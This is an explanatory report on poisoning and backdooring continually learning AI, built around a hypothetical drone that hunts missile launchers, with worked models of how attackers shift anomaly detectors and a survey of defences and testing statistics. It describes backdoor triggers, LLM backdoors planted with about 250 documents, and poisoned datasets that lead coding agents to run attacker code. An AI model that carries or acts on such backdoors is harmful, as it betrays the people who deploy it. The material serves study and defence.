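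A backdoor is a learned fault that shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose the enemy gets hold of some training images of launchers, edits a square metal plate onto each roof and changes the labels to "truck". The network learns to treat the plate as a sign of a truck. It still recognises launchers without the plate, so it does well in ordinary tests. Later the enemy fits real plates to its launchers, and the drone ignores those launchers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the research literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use.

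A plate can also fool a network that nobody has poisoned, either because its shape happens to confuse the network or because the enemy designed it to, which is called evasion. An analyst watching the launcher drive past couldn't distinguish these cases from poisoning without examining the network or its training images.

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) consider which of these attacks would be realistic against a military system. They think an enemy is unlikely to get inside a well-protected camera to alter its images, and that testers would notice if a network failed completely on one class of object. They consider a physical patch on a tank or building more plausible. This assessment depends on the army protecting its data well, and they also point out that military developers increasingly use public datasets and ready-made models made by other people.

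An enemy could therefore tamper with a dataset or model before the army obtains it. Researchers have designed backdoors that survive retraining of a model's last few layers, so a poisoned model can be dangerous even if the army retrains it on clean data. The risk extends beyond image recognition. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and saved models can cause AI coding agents to run an attacker's code. An army that used such an agent to write the drone's software could end up with compromised software even if the drone's own network was sound.

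With federated learning, the enemy might not need to alter any images. A captured drone could send false parameter changes to the server, which would average them into the network that all 20 drones use. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning. The enemy would usually need to control a large share of the drones to lower the network's overall accuracy this way. One or two might be enough to plant a backdoor, but it tends to fade if those drones stop taking part.

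| Attack | What the enemy must control | What the enemy must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | What the drone's camera sees | Nothing for a simple disguise; this network or a similar one for a calculated pattern |
| Poisoning of general accuracy | Often a large share of the training images or labels | Little if it can change many labels; more if it can change only a few images |
| Targeted poisoning | A few training images, sometimes without their labels | Which vehicles to affect, and usually something about the network |
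| Backdoor | Some of the training, and later the vehicle with the trigger | Which trigger the network has learned |
| Tampering with a purchased dataset or model | A supplier's files or code | Which products the army is likely to use |

### Decoys, jamming and searches that repeat themselves

Some faults belong in more than one cell of the classification. Suppose the enemy parks an inflatable launcher beside the road. The drone gives it a score of 0.9, the operator approves the attack and the missile destroys the decoy. So far this is evasion, and it has fooled both the operator and the network.

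The army then stores the image with the label "launcher". If the army never retrains the network, the decoy can do no further damage. If the image enters Sunday's training set, the network learns from a wrong label and may become more likely to flag harmless things that look like the decoy. This is poisoning if the enemy intended it, and an accidental by-product of evasion if the enemy only wanted the army to waste a missile. The new parameters are the same in both cases, so an investigator would need other evidence of intent, such as captured orders.

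Jamming can also have effects that the enemy didn't plan. A jammer that fills a drone's video with static corrupts the input only until the jamming stops. A transmitter that sends false satellite-navigation signals may do more lasting harm, because the drone stores its position with each image. Suppose analysts label the images by matching them to a list of places where scouts have confirmed launchers. If the recorded position is off by three kilometres, they may label a launcher "truck" and a passing truck "launcher". These errors would corrupt the training set, though the enemy may have intended only to disrupt the drone's navigation.

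Even if the army deletes every jammed image, the remaining data can still be misleading. The enemy has the most reason to jam the drone near its own launchers, so the images that are left will show too few launchers and too little of the ground where they operate.

A feedback loop can distort a record without enemy action or false entries. Suppose equal numbers of launchers use a northern and a southern road, and each flight over either road finds one launcher. In the first week, for no particular reason, the army sends six flights north and four south, so it records six launchers in the north and four in the south. From then on, a planning program sends all ten of each week's flights to the road with more recorded launchers. After the second week, 16 of the 20 recorded launchers are in the north, and the program will never send another flight south.

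Each of the 20 records is accurate, so checking them one by one would not reveal the mistake. Someone would also have to count the flights to see that 16 launchers in 16 flights is the same rate as four in four. The language-model agent at headquarters could make this mistake through its notes. If the enemy noticed the pattern, it could deliberately prolong this accidental fault by putting decoys on the northern road.

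### What is publicly known about military cases

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an enemy poisoning a military AI system in the field. The documented cases are civilian. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and the company took it down within a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software, to make it misclassify that family.

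Vassilev and colleagues point out that all three systems learned continuously from new data, which allowed the attackers to corrupt them after release. They also think poisoning is difficult in the real world because it requires some control over training. An army that retrains on images of its enemy gives the enemy a little of that control, because the enemy decides what to put in front of the camera.

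In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' AI. He thinks that recruiting an engineer inside the adversary's programme would be the riskiest method but the most likely to work.

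Conti writes that using human agents in this way "is not hypothetical". Conti's evidence is that more than 90% of Chinese students who take AI doctorates in the United States stay there afterwards. This suggests that spies might find people to recruit, but it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a weapon's data.

The proposal could also endanger civilians. Conti accepts that a poisoned system might misidentify something and cause physical destruction, and recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. That restriction would be hard to guarantee, because a drone that has learned to ignore American launchers may still fire its missile at something else.

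The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare. A country that had poisoned an enemy's drones would want to keep it secret, and a country that discovered poisoning in its own drones might not want to admit it. The victim might also misread the evidence, since forty mislabelled pictures of pipe lorries could come from an enemy agent or a careless volunteer.

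## How bad data builds up in a system that keeps learning

One picture of a decoy in a training set may do little harm, but each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so small errors in the same direction can add up over many weeks. The changed model may then accept data the original would have rejected.

### A detector with a moving centre

Suppose the launcher-hunting drone has a second, much simpler program that learns what ordinary traffic looks like and ignores it. For each vehicle, it measures how much warmer the load is than the air. Civilian loads are typically 10 degrees warmer, so the program starts with its centre *c* at 10. It accepts any reading within *R* = 5 degrees of the centre as ordinary and reports everything else to the operator. A launcher's reading is 25, which is 3*R* from the centre, so the program reports it.

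To keep up with the seasons, the program shifts its centre a fraction *a* of the way towards each reading *x* that it accepts:

*c* ← *c* + *a*(*x* − *c*)

Suppose every reading is hostile and lies at the upper edge of the accepted range, at *c* + *R*. Each one moves the centre by *aR*. If *a* is 0.01, each shift is only 0.05 degrees, but 200 readings move the centre by 2*R*, to 20 degrees. A launcher at 25 degrees is then just inside the accepted range, so the program ignores it. The program accepted all 200 readings as ordinary because each was within the accepted range when it arrived.

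A program with a longer memory is harder to mislead. Suppose the centre is the plain average of 1,000 past readings and all later ones. The first hostile reading moves it by *R*/1,001, the next by *R*/1,002, and so on. After *i* hostile readings it has moved by about *R* ln(1 + *i*/1,000), so moving it by 2*R* takes about 1,000 × (e² − 1) ≈ 6,400 hostile readings.

Part of the difference between 200 and 6,400 comes from how much weight each program gives a new reading at the start. With *a* = 0.001, which is close to the averaging program's initial weight, the first program would need 2,000 hostile readings. The rest comes from the averaging program's growing memory, which matters more as the distance increases. Moving the centre by 5*R* would take the first program 5,000 readings and the averaging program about 147,000.

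In this model, the long memory that makes the averaging program harder to mislead also makes it slower to adjust to real changes. If a change in the weather made every civilian load 2.5 degrees warmer overnight, the program with *a* = 0.01 would make up 90% of the difference after 230 readings, less than a day's traffic on this road. The averaging program would need 9,000 readings, which would take more than four weeks.

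Both patterns have been known since at least 2010. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) credit Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph with showing in 2006 that if the program remembers everything, the number of hostile readings an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance. Such a program is hard to mislead, but it adapts more and more slowly. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied programs that remember only a fixed number of readings, *n*, and found that an attacker needs just *n* hostile readings for each *R* of distance. This is the same result as for the toy program with *a* = 1/*n*.

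It made little difference which old reading the program dropped to make room for a new one. Kloft and Laskov tried dropping the old reading most similar to the new one, which keeps the memory varied. In their simulations the centre still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when each reading contained more numbers. A detector that works on whole images may therefore be more vulnerable, since even a small thermal image has thousands of numbers.

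### When only some of the readings are hostile

An enemy will rarely control all the traffic on a road. Let a share *f* of the readings be hostile, and let all the others lie exactly at the true centre of 10 degrees. When the centre has moved by *D*, a hostile reading pushes it up by *aR* and an honest one pulls it back by *aD*. The average change per reading is

*a*[*fR* − (1 − *f*)*D*]

which is zero when *D* = *fR*/(1 − *f*). If a fifth of the readings are hostile, the centre settles at an average of 0.25*R*, or 1.25 degrees, above where it should be. The program then accepts readings up to about 16.25 degrees instead of 15, and it will still report a launcher at 25 however long the enemy keeps going.

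The learning rate *a* does not appear in this result. A program that adapts faster reaches the same average displacement sooner, but it strays further from that average by chance.

Those chance movements matter because the formula works only while honest readings keep pulling the centre back. When *f* reaches one half, the average displacement is *R*, and honest readings lie at the edge of the accepted range. If the centre moves any further, the program rejects all of them and learns only from the enemy. Bad luck can cause this at a lower *f*. At *f* = 0.4, the average displacement is two thirds of *R*. From there, a program with *a* = 0.1 would start rejecting honest readings after four hostile ones in a row, and a run of four is bound to happen soon. With *a* = 0.01, it would take 34 in a row.

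Assuming that every genuine reading is exactly 10 degrees also makes the program look more resistant to bad data than it would be in practice. Real loads vary, and as the centre moves up, the program first rejects the coolest ones, which would have lowered the centre most. The table shows the size of this effect in the toy model.

| Where the honest readings lie | Average displacement when 10% of readings are hostile | Hostile share above which the centre runs away |
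| --- | --- | --- |
| All at the true centre | 0.11*R* | One half |
| Spread evenly up to *R*/2 on either side | 0.11*R* | One third |
| Spread evenly up to *R* on either side | 0.25*R* | One fifth |

In the bottom row, the program accepts a share 1 − *D*/2*R* of the honest readings, and those it accepts lie *D*/2 below its centre on average. Their combined pull is strongest at *D* = *R*, where it can balance at most one hostile reading in five. An army that relied on the simple formula would expect a displacement of 0.25*R* at that share, but with any larger share the honest readings could no longer hold the centre in place.

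Kloft and Laskov proved the formula *fR*/(1 − *f*) assuming that the program accepts every honest reading, wherever its centre has moved. They called this assumption artificial and replaced it with a limit on false alarms. If the program rejects more than a set share of honest readings, it returns to a safe state and stops learning. With a limit of 0.5% and a fifth of the readings hostile, the average displacement stays below 0.26*R*. But this guarantee depends on measuring the false alarms correctly, which is hard if nobody knows which vehicles are honest.

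### A test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov also tested their theory on 2,950 real requests to a web server and 20 kinds of attack. An attacker with full control of the traffic had to replace at most 35% of the 250 requests the program remembered before the program accepted an attack as normal. An attacker with only partial control needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack, the formula gave a threshold of 15.2%, and in a simulation that attack failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

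These shares are small because the attacks lay only 0.06*R* to 0.18*R* outside the accepted range, so the centre did not have to move far. Less bad data would also be needed to hide a launcher whose reading was closer to that of ordinary traffic. The launcher that reads 25 degrees is far enough away that the program could still detect it after a good deal of corruption. If its crew insulated the load so that it read 16 degrees, the program would still report it at first, but a hostile share of one sixth could move the centre far enough to hide it.

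This is one of the better tests for judging a military sensor, because it used real web traffic and an attacker who could add data but not change existing data. An enemy on a public road is in a similar position, but can't control a truck's heat as precisely as an attacker can choose the characters of a web request.

### Misleading a classifier one example at a time

The drone's main network learns from labelled images, so it has no single centre for an attacker to shift. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied a simple classifier that updates itself after every labelled example. They gave it streams of 400 examples, such as handwritten ones and sevens, or legitimate emails and spam. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could change a limited number of examples, each within a permitted range.

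Attackers who considered the order of the examples did more damage than those who ignored it or simply reversed some labels. They also had an easier task when they only had to corrupt the classifier at the end of the stream than when they had to cause errors throughout. This is a little worrying for an army that retrains its network every week and flies only the resulting version.

Wang and Chaudhuri found a result that seems to contradict the lesson of the moving centre. They tested a constant learning rate, one that fell slowly and one that fell quickly. The classifier whose rate fell quickly was the most vulnerable, even though it was adapting the least by the end. They think this is because its final state depended heavily on a few early examples.

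The averaging program has the same weakness if it starts with little data. With only 10 past readings instead of 1,000, fewer than 70 hostile readings would move its centre by 2*R*, a third of the number it takes to move the fast program's centre that far. Slow learning protects a system only if it has already learned from plenty of good data. A drone that has just arrived over an unfamiliar road could therefore be easy to mislead, even if it later becomes very stable.

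Wang and Chaudhuri assumed an attacker who knew every future example, which no enemy could. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studied an attacker without this advantage, who saw each example as it arrived, could change it before the program learned from it, and had to guess from past data what would come next. The paper scored attacks on how far the program was from the attacker's goal and how much the attacker changed the data, with lower scores being better for the attacker.

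| Attacker, in a simulation of 500 examples | Total cost |
| --- | --- |
| Makes no changes | 3,643 |
| Considers only the current example | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead by guessing future examples | 1,265 |
| Knows all future examples | 1,256 |

An attacker who planned ahead did almost as well as one who knew what data was coming. The same was true in seven tests on real data. In three others, the attacker had only enough computing time to look 20 examples ahead instead of 80, and did worse. An army therefore gets little protection from its enemy not knowing which trucks will pass next week.

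But the attacker still knew the exact state of the program after every update and could alter every example. The enemy in the launcher hunt can't alter pictures of other people's trucks, and it learns about the drone's network mainly by seeing what the drone attacks. If the army retrains weekly, the enemy can see the effect of its last attempt only once a week. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, found that against a weaker and more realistic attacker, success depended on how easy the learning problem was, and telling launchers under tarpaulins from trucks is not easy.

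### Making a network forget

An attacker can also cause the catastrophic forgetting that sometimes happens by accident. *BrainWash* (2023) describes an attack that works even when engineers have limited how much the parameters for old tasks can change.

The attacker has the trained network and clean data from its latest task, but doesn't know which protective method the engineers use or its settings. The attacker uses the network to reconstruct rough versions of the older training data, then alters the new data so that training on it damages the network's old abilities. In tests on five learning methods and three image datasets, the networks became worse at their earlier tasks.

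A "cautious" version of the attack also preserves accuracy on the latest task. In the launcher hunt, the army would have no reason to suspect the damage unless it also tested the network on old pictures.

In war, an enemy could plausibly get some of what this attacker needs. It might recover the network from a crashed drone, and it has plenty of recent pictures of its own launchers. But the attacker in the experiment also alters the training images directly, by calculated amounts. To do that, the enemy would need access to the army's files. Otherwise, it would have to produce a similar effect with real objects in front of a moving camera, which *BrainWash* does not attempt.

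### Adapting to the current batch

Some models adapt even faster. In test-time adaptation, a model receives a batch of unlabelled images, adjusts itself to them, and then classifies them. This can help when fog, for example, makes new images differ from the training data.

A common way to adjust is to measure each image relative to the rest of its batch. Suppose a program processes a batch of 200 vehicles and reports any whose load is at least 12 degrees warmer than the batch average. If 199 civilian loads read 10 and a launcher reads 25, the average is about 10, so the program reports the launcher. If ten of the civilian loads read 110, the average rises to about 15. The launcher still reads 25, but that is now only about 10 degrees above average, so the program misses it.

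Wu, Jia and colleagues exploited this effect in image recognisers in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023). They put hostile images into batches of 200 and tried to make the model give one untouched image a particular wrong label. The table gives the range of success rates across six methods of adaptation. The test collections contain ordinary photographs with added noise, blur, snow and similar distortions. CIFAR-10-C has 10 kinds of object, CIFAR-100-C has 100 and ImageNet-C has 1,000.

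| Test collection | Hostile images in a batch of 200 | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 23–26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 26–47% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | Almost 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 58–81% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 93–99% |

These rates assume an attacker who knows the model's current parameters and can see every other image in the batch, including the target. Wu and colleagues suggest a malicious insider as an example. The equivalent for the drone would be an enemy who could watch the army's video and calculate a response before the network processed it.

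*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests a weaker attacker, who knows the original model but not its later changes, cannot see other people's images, and has to add hostile images while the model is already in use. The next table compares a frozen model with two that adapt. One uses TENT, a simple method that adjusts the model to make its guesses more confident, and the other uses ROID, a more elaborate method. The figures are error rates on untouched images. "Attacked" means the most damaging of the seven attacks tested on the two CIFAR collections, or of the five tested on ImageNet-C, with the hostile images spread evenly over time.

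| Test collection | Frozen model | TENT | TENT, attacked | ROID | ROID, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | 44% | 20% | 74% | 16% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46% | 60% | 92% | 29% | 32% |
| ImageNet-C | 82% | 63% | 78% | 53% | 60% |

Su and colleagues conclude that these methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. That is true of ROID, which made far fewer errors under attack than the frozen model made without one, so a rule against all learning in operation would have made the system worse in these tests. It is not true of TENT. On CIFAR-10-C, TENT performed much better than the frozen model when there was no attack, but much worse than the frozen model when it was attacked.

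TENT also did worse than the frozen model on CIFAR-100-C when nobody attacked it, probably because it was training on its own mistakes as the type of image distortion changed.

None of these results comes from a thermal camera. The attacker also made the hostile images by adjusting digital files in small steps, which an enemy can't do to a truck. The weakness in the batch average would carry over more easily, because something unusual in view, such as a burning building, could be enough to trigger it.

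### Why 250 documents can be enough

In the moving-centre model, damage depends on the share of hostile data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that for one kind of attack on language models, the number of hostile documents matters instead. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever it read a certain phrase.

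The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave existing models further training, which is closer to what an army does when it updates a network. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

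This differs from the formula *fR*/(1 − *f*) because clean data have a different effect in the two cases. In the formula, every clean reading pulls the moving centre back. For a language model, a clean document that doesn't contain the trigger does little to make the model unlearn what the trigger means. The documents that do contain it are all poisoned, so the share that matters is close to 100% however much other text there is. The mislabelled pipe trucks are similar, because the training set had so few correctly labelled pictures of them.

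Souly and colleagues kept training one poisoned model on clean text only, and its backdoor, which made it switch from English to German, slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text, in ways they could not yet explain.

The number 250 should not be used as a rule of thumb for drones. It applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor survives the safety training that normally follows. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, also differs from learning in the field. It uses many millions of documents from the public web, where anyone can publish, so 250 hostile ones are hard to notice. The launcher-hunting drone films only about 2,010 vehicles in a week, so 250 hostile images would be about an eighth of the week's images, and an analyst could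 look through all of them in a few hours.

The study matters more for the language-model agent at headquarters. Its underlying model probably learned from text on the public web, which the army is unlikely to have chosen or read. The model could therefore contain a backdoor before the agent stores its first note.

A system that keeps learning after release can be corrupted while it is in use. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day. They could see each reply and adjust their next message at once, whereas an enemy usually gets much less feedback from a drone. Even so, Tay shows that a system that learns from the public all day can go badly wrong before its next weekly review.

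### What changes with a camera above a road

The hostile readings in the toy model lie exactly at the edge of the accepted range. An enemy would have to know where the centre was to place them there, and control what the camera measured as the weather and viewing angle changed. If the hostile readings lay on average only half as far from the centre, hostile vehicles making up a fifth of the traffic would move it by 0.125*R* instead of 0.25*R*. Readings beyond the edge would be worse for the enemy, because the program would reject them and report the vehicles to the operator.

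To supply a quarter of the week's readings on one road, the enemy would have to add 670 vehicles to the 2,010 that already pass. But if the drone updates itself during flight, the enemy's share of its most recent readings matters instead, and on a quiet road at night a handful of vehicles could be most of the traffic. Pooling images from 20 drones before an update would make such a local majority matter much less, provided that the other drones were filming different traffic.

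Repeated sightings can also distort the count even when no enemy is tampering with the data. A quarry lorry that passes ten times a day supplies 70 readings a week. If a program counts these as 70 different vehicles, its estimate of a typical vehicle will gradually shift towards that lorry.

Labels are far scarcer than images, so fewer wrong ones are enough to do damage. If the drone learns only from its operator's eight decisions a week, an operator who approves every alert makes a quarter of the labels wrong. The enemy would need 670 vehicles to corrupt the same share of the readings.

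## Screening data and testing updates

An army that retrains its drones at a base can stop some of this corruption with an update gate, a set of checks that a changed model must pass before it replaces the one in use. An update gate can't protect a drone that changes its own network in flight, because the drone uses the new network before anyone can test it.

| Step | In the launcher hunt |
| --- | --- |
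| Record origins | Each image gets a record of the drone, time, place and person who labelled it |
| Quarantine | New images wait two weeks before anyone trains on them |
| Screen | Software removes duplicates and images that look out of place |
| Train | The base trains a candidate network while the drones keep flying with the current one |
| Test | Both networks score the same protected images |
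| Approve | An officer who did not train the candidate accepts or rejects it |
| Release | Two of the 20 drones get the candidate for a week |
| Monitor | Analysts watch the images, alerts and refusals for changes |
| Restore | The army reloads the old network if the new one misbehaves |

Much of the public advice on the early steps comes from *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers AI systems in general and calls for new checks each time new data or user feedback enters a model, which for the drone means every Sunday.

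### Before training

The guidance recommends logging every change to the data in a signed record that people can add to but not rewrite. It also recommends hashes, which are short codes that software computes from files. Changing a single pixel in an image changes its hash, so the army can compute the hash when an image arrives and again just before training. If the two hashes differ, someone has altered the file or a fault has damaged it. This check would reveal tampering by an insider who edited metal plates onto stored pictures of launchers.

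Hashes also help protect public data. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace the images. According to the NSA and its partners, an attacker could gain enough control to poison one such collection for as little as $60. Checking each image's hash at download detects replaced images.

But a photograph of an inflatable launcher passes all these checks, because the file is genuine and nobody has changed it since the drone took it. If the enemy was sending false navigation signals, the army will also have signed the wrong position.

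Quarantine gives other evidence time to arrive. In two weeks, a scout might report that the launcher was a balloon, or a satellite might photograph it in the same spot ten days running. The guidance similarly advises websites such as Wikipedia to hold edits for review before publishing a copy of their data, so that an attacker has to keep control of the data for longer. Quarantine doesn't correct a wrong label unless someone checks it again.

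Next, software looks for near-duplicates and unusual images. Removing near-duplicates would stop the quarry lorry from counting as 70 vehicles a week. Removing unusual images is riskier, because they are likely to include the images the army most needs, those of launchers under new camouflage. Suppose the enemy has planted 40 images among the week's 2,010, and the screen removes 90% of the planted images and 5% of the rest. It discards 36 planted images and about 100 genuine ones.

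A careful enemy can also supply data that passes the screen. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which such defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. The heat detector with the moving centre was itself a screen, and it accepted all 200 readings that misled it.

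### Training that tolerates some bad data

Some hostile images will get through screening, so engineers have tried to make training less sensitive to them. The simplest advice from the NSA and its partners is to add clean data until it outnumbers the bad, if there are few bad examples. This works when the clean examples counteract the bad ones, but it did little to stop the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

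In federated learning, robust averaging replaces the plain average with one that extreme values affect less. Suppose 19 honest drones report changes to one parameter, spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3, and a captured drone reports 10. The plain average is 0.69, more than twice the highest honest value. The median, or middle value, is about 0.21, and so is a trimmed average that leaves out the two highest and two lowest values.

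If the enemy has captured five drones and each reports 0.3, equal to the highest of the 15 honest values, the plain average is 0.225 and the median is 0.236. The median then does slightly worse than the average it was meant to improve on. The median can also discard good information. If only three drones have flown over snow and learned to recognise launchers under white sheets, the values from the other 17 will determine the median.

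A certified defence comes with a proof that a stated amount of bad data can do only limited damage. Most of these proofs assume that the attacker corrupts a fixed dataset once. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) presents proofs that hold even if the attacker watches the model learn and chooses each bad example in response.

One of the defences they consider pulls the model back towards a fixed value at every step. For the heat detector, let *c* be the centre's distance from its original 10 degrees, *x* the distance of a new reading from the same point, and *σ* the strength of the pull. The update becomes

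*c* ← (1 − *a* − *aσ*)*c* + *ax*

If a share *f* of the readings are hostile and lie at *B*, and the honest ones lie at zero, the centre settles on average at *fB*/(1 + *σ*), where *σ* is the strength of the pull. With a fifth of the readings hostile and *B* at 5 degrees, the centre settles at 1 degree without the pull and at half a degree when *σ* is 1. But if the weather makes every civilian load 2.5 degrees warmer, a program with *σ* at 1 will only ever adjust by 1.25 degrees. Bose and colleagues choose *σ* by weighing ordinary accuracy against the worst case. So far they can compute their guarantees only for averages and simple two-class models, which are much simpler than a network that reads thermal images.

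Another certified defence splits the training data. Suppose the army divides its 10,000 images among 25 networks, 400 each, using a rule that ignores the labels. The networks then vote on each vehicle. A wrong label can affect only the network that trained on it, so it can change at most one vote. If 21 networks vote "truck" and 4 vote "launcher", eight wrong labels could at worst narrow the vote to 13 to 12, so the answer would still be "truck".

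The drawback is that each network learns from very little data. The army's collection has only 10 pictures of trucks carrying pipes, so at least 15 of the 25 networks would never have trained on one. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies data made up of items and the links between them. In one of its tests, splitting the data 100 ways cut accuracy to just over 20%, even without an attack. A better way of training the separate models brought it back to roughly 70–80%.

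More splitting does not always strengthen the guarantee either. The standard calculation assumes that one wrong label can change a network's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculated how many wrong labels each network could withstand. The table gives the number of wrong labels at which at least half of the correctly classified test pictures were certain to keep their classification.

| Test collection | Few networks | Many networks |
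| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 219 wrong labels with 10 networks | 173 with 1,000 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 356 wrong labels with 12 networks | 82 with 1,200 |

They also tested a single network on all of CIFAR-10, and could still guarantee some of its answers with 1,000 wrong labels, or 2% of the training set. However, the guarantees are exact only for idealised networks of infinite width, and they cover wrong labels but not altered pictures. The method first learns general features from the unlabelled pictures, assuming that nobody has tampered with them. An army can't safely assume that when its enemy controls what appears in front of the camera.

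A model that keeps learning may have no guarantee against corrupted data. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) studied methods that limit how far each update can move the model. They asked when such a model is guaranteed to approach the best possible accuracy in the long run, even though an attacker who knows its current state corrupts some batches of data.

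| Batches the attacker corrupts | Strength of each attack | Pushes in a consistent direction? | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed share, for as long as learning continues | Limited | Yes | None |
| A fixed share | Unlimited | Either | None |
| A fixed number in total | Unlimited | Either | Yes, with a check on consecutive updates |
| A fixed share | Limited | No | Yes, with suitable settings |

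The first row, in which an enemy puts out similar decoys every third week, is the worrying one. Limited, consistent poisoned data looks statistically the same as a real change in the world, so a defence strict enough to block it would also stop the system from learning about real changes.

Occasional attacks are easier to stop, but rejecting every large update would not work, because a large update might come from either a poisoned batch or a clean one correcting earlier damage. Hu and Duan therefore compare the last two updates in a way that cancels out the influence of everything before them.

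Their negative result shows that bad cases exist, not that every system will fail. But it suggests that the army can't rely on statistics from the drones' own images alone. The army also needs evidence that is harder for the enemy to influence, such as reports from scouts who have seen the vehicles up close.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

The army should next test the candidate on images that nobody has used for training, and keep those images from the people who train the network. The images should include old scenes as well as new ones, so that the test would reveal whether the network had lost what it had learned about green tarpaulins.

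Suppose the candidate correctly ignores 3,000 different civilian trucks. If the chance of a false match on each truck is *p*, the chance of no false matches is (1 − *p*)^3,000. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the army can say with 95% confidence that the false-match rate is below about 0.1%. For any large number *n* of tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

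| Test result | False-match rate is below, with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| No failures on 3,000 trucks | 0.10% |
| One failure on 3,000 trucks | 0.16% |
| No failures on 30,000 trucks | 0.01% |
| No failures on 30 pictures each of 100 trucks, if each truck's pictures all succeed or fail together | 3% |

A rate of 0.1% still means two wrongly flagged trucks among the 2,000 that pass in a week, as many as the drone flagged at the start. A perfect score on 3,000 trucks is therefore not enough to show that the candidate is better. Misses are even harder to measure, because with ten launchers on the road each week, it would take almost six years for 3,000 of them to pass the camera.

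The 95% also applies to only one attempt by one network. A network with a true rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of a perfect score. If the army tried 20 such networks and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one would pass would be 64%. A team that keeps retraining until a network passes will eventually get one that passes by luck.

Comparing the two networks picture by picture can reveal more than their overall scores. Suppose they disagree about 12 of the 3,000 pictures, and the current network is right about ten of those and the candidate about two. The candidate's accuracy is only 0.27 percentage points lower, but if the networks were equally good, a split at least this bad for the candidate would occur only about 2% of the time. If the army accepted a loss of this size every Sunday, accuracy would fall by more than five points in 20 weeks. It should therefore compare each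 candidate with the last fully tested network as well as with last week's.

These limits apply only to conditions like those in the test. If no test picture shows a launcher with a metal plate on its roof, a network with the metal-plate backdoor will pass as easily as a clean one, whether it faces 3,000 tests or three million.

Testers can fit plates, stickers and odd paintwork to their own vehicles, but this finds only the triggers they think of. They are also unlikely to come across a trigger by chance. If it appears by accident in one picture in 100,000, a test with 3,000 pictures has about a 3% chance of including it.

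### From approval to restoring the old network

An officer can notice things that a test score leaves out, such as nearly all the week's launchers coming from one road. But the officer sees only what the report includes, and after 40 Sundays of clean results will be tempted to sign it without reading. Showing the officer the 12 pictures on which the networks disagree might help, and they would take only a few minutes to examine.

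Releasing the candidate to two drones first tests it on real roads and limits the damage if it is faulty. Those drones would film about 4,000 trucks in a week, so a fault that affected one truck in 1,000 would have a 98% chance of appearing at least once, though somebody would still have to recognise it. An operator can refuse an attack on a lorry carrying pipes and report the mistake, but nobody receives an alert about a launcher that the network ignores. The trial can also miss a backdoor, because the enemy can keep the metal plates that trigger it in a warehouse until all 20 drones have the new network.

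Monitoring can miss faults in the same way. Suppose a drone flags two trucks in a normal week, and the army investigates whenever a drone flags six or more. If weekly numbers vary randomly around their average, a drone with a healthy network will trigger an investigation in about 2% of weeks. A drone with a faulty network that flags three times as many trucks will trigger one in only 55%. Pooling the figures from all 20 drones makes the fault obvious within a week, because the weekly total rises from about 40 trucks to about 120.

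If poisoning makes the network miss half the launchers it used to detect, the average number it flags each week falls from six to three. But an unpoisoned network will also flag three or fewer in about 15% of weeks, and there may have been fewer launchers on the road. The army would need scouts or satellites to find out why the count was low.

According to guidance from the NSA and its partners, a gradual change is more likely to be drift, and an abrupt one is more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. This may be true of most attacks, but the rule is dangerous to rely on against an enemy who has months to make small changes, as in the heat detector example, where the centre moved by only a twentieth of a degree at a time.

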